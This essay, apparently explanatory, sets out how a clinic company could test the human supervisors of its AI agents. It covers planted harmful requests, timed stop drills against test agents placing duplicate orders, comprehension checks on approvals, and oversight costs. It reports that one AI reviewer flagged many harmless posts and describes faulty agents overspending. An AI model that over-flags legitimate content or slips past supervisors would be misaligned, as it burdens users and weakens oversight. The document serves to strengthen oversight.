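Airports have used the same method for years. Their X-ray systems add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags and record whether the screener presses a button in response. If she does, the system immediately shows her that the weapon was a test, and she inspects the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

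They found that about 100 images per screener gave a score reliable enough for a first indication of who performs better. When a poor score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend higher reliability, which took over 200 images on average. Screeners who did well on planted images were also more likely to find real objects that undercover testers carried in their bags. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real objects, so a 90% score does not mean a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

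Scores at the airport also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy ones as scores approach 90%.

The clinic company handles too few requests to use the airport's rate of planting. The airport planted images on 2.9% of bags, and at that rate the company would plant about one request a day and need over four months to collect 100 answers. If it plants four a day, it will have 100 answers in 25 working days. If the team catches 80 of those 100 planted requests, its true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to judge the arrangement. Scoring each supervisor separately would take three times as long.

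Testing people in a special session would be quicker but might overstate their performance. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the daily work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%.

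Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer is in daily screening. It appears in about 0.3% of those cases, compared with half the cases in the test session, and people search less carefully for something they rarely find. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, a supervisor who catches 88% of harmful requests in training may do considerably worse in routine work.

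Planting harmful requests can make people more alert because they see such requests more often, and airports plant tests partly for that reason. With four planted requests among 44, the clinic company would measure how well its supervisors perform when they expect tests. If the company then stopped planting requests, the score would probably overstate the supervisors' catch rate.

The hospital study also shows how to keep tests harmless and fair. All the radiologists had agreed to take part. The planted cases had fictitious names and numbers and never led to an official report. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal finding learned that the case was a test. Half the planted cases were healthy, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as misses. The clinic company should likewise tell its supervisors that it plants requests, and it should include some unusual but harmless ones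 to check whether supervisors refuse them unnecessarily.

### Who runs the tests, and what happens next

US airport screeners failed 67 of 70 undercover tests, ABC News reported in 2015. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80% in another round, and attributed the failures to the screeners, their equipment or their procedures. Screeners at the European airport passed 79% of undercover tests, but the US and European results aren't comparable because the tests may have differed in difficulty.

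The inspectors' findings did not always lead to repairs. Since 2015, they had submitted nine weaknesses for repair through a new process. By September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2019 review of the programme by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. In some cases, choosing an office to start the work had taken up to seven months. GAO recommended deadlines for each step and a way to escalate missed ones.

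It also found problems with tests that airport staff ran themselves. The security agency later concluded that the results were not reliable enough for national analysis and designed a new programme. Someone outside the clinic company's team of supervisors should therefore write and score the planted requests, and the company should assign someone to fix each weakness by a set date.

### An answer key for people and AI supervisors

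Planted cases can also show whether people and software are equally good at the same job. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has specialists label a "golden set" of posts under its content rules, then scores everyone else against their answers. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compared reviewers on sexual content, using a single non-expert reviewer as the baseline:

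| Reviewer | Share of violating posts caught | Share of harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 4.0 points higher | 2.8 points lower |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.0 points higher | 20.0 points higher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced instructions | 22.5 points higher | 47.7 points higher |

Gemini flagged far more harmless posts, but a company that looked only at the first column would choose it. These are older models, and Pinterest says its production systems combine several reviewers, so the table is a better reason to measure both errors than to choose a particular model.

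Pinterest repeats the test in two ways. It tests the AI on new posts to see whether changes in what people upload have made it less accurate. It also retests the same AI on an old set of posts, where a different score would point to a technical fault, since neither the posts nor the instructions have changed. The clinic company could run both tests on its AI supervisors and should repeat them whenever it changes its agents. That may be often, because McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* says companies often need to adjust working agents every couple of days.

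An answer key is especially important for a small team. If three supervisors all misunderstand the rule on shared databases in the same way, they will agree with one another, and the company may mistake their agreement for accuracy. *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, an engineering post about people who transcribe audio, makes the same point about three listeners who all mishear a word. Auditors also make mistakes, which *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) tries to measure, so the company should check both answers when an audit contradicts a supervisor.

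### Stop drills and questions for approvers

A catch rate measures only how well people answer requests, so the company can run timed drills to test override. It gives a few test agents a copy of the ordering system and pretend money, then has them place duplicate orders without warning the supervisors. Someone records when the alert arrives, when the supervisor decides to act and when the last test agent stops.

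The company should base the target time on the loss it can accept. If faulty agents spend 500 euros a minute and the company can afford to lose 10,000, it has 20 minutes from the first bad order to the last. To meet that target, it would have to lower the limit or find an earlier warning rather than speed up its supervisors, because the fault with the gloves took 22 minutes just to trip the limit.

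The company should record whether the supervisor took the right action, as well as how quickly. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, guidance for people who review online content, separates missed violations from cases where a reviewer takes the wrong action. A supervisor who pauses all 1,000 agents to stop five has made the second kind of mistake. The company should also check whether any paused agent restarted, and hold some drills at lunchtime or with the main screen switched off.

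To find out whether consent is informed, the company can question supervisors about requests they have just approved. After about four approvals a day, and before the action goes ahead, a short form hides the request and asks:

- What will change, and for how many clinics?
- What is the worst plausible result?
- What will nobody be able to undo?
- Does this yes cover anything after today?

Someone else compares the answers with the request. A supervisor who approved a software fix for 200 clinics but thinks it applies to one has not given informed consent. She can still withdraw her approval, so the question is a safeguard as well as a test. If several supervisors get the same question wrong, unclear wording in the request is a more likely cause than carelessness.

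### Which requests change anything?

The company should also count how often a request changes what happens. A supervisor might refuse, reduce an order or choose an alternative. Suppose the month's figures are:

| Type of request | Requests | Outcomes changed | Minutes of review per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from a new supplier | 280 | 56 | 50 |
| Install a fix at every clinic | 120 | 2 | 600 |

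Two changes could justify continuing to ask supervisors about software fixes if either prevented a day's closure of 200 clinics. The number may be low because the agents propose good fixes or because the supervisors approve bad ones. The company can test this by planting bad fixes among the requests. If supervisors catch most of them, the agents' own fixes are probably good, and the company could consider relying on override with a slower, staged release. If supervisors miss most of them, the company needs to improve the ten-minute review before it can tell whether the agents' fixes are good.

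### What the oversight costs

McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The estimate excludes the fixed costs of computing infrastructure and of the staff who maintain the agents. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and its article does not include the data behind the estimate.

The share could be very different at the clinic company. Its three supervisors, at $60 an hour, cost $1,440 a day, or about 0.9 cents per action. If each action requires an AI model to read 20,000 tokens, the reading would cost $16,000 a day with GPT-5.5 and $640 with an older lightweight model, at the July 2026 prices that McKinsey quotes. Excluding the cost of the text the model writes, supervision would be 8% of the combined cost in the first case and 69% in the second. Oversight's share may therefore be high only because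 the model is cheap.

The share of work that people review also matters. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of the cases in which agents open an account for a new bank customer. If the clinic company's agents each finish one task an hour, they complete 8,000 a day. Reviewing 10% to 20% of those at three minutes each would keep 8 to 15 supervisors busy with nothing else, while the 84 audits cover about 1% of the day's tasks.

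Heavy oversight can still be worth paying for. In McKinsey's illustrative example, the cost of opening an account falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. Pinterest cut the cost of one task much further, by more than 30-fold, when it replaced people with AI. It had previously estimated how common banned content was by taking the majority vote of three reviewers. Pinterest still pays specialists to maintain the answer key used to check the AI, whose accuracy could otherwise decline unnoticed.

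Testing would take the clinic company's three supervisors 57 minutes a day in total, less than 6% of their attention. Each day, four planted requests take 40 minutes and questions about four approvals take 8. A monthly one-hour drill for all three averages 9 minutes a day. Someone would also need time to write and score the tests.
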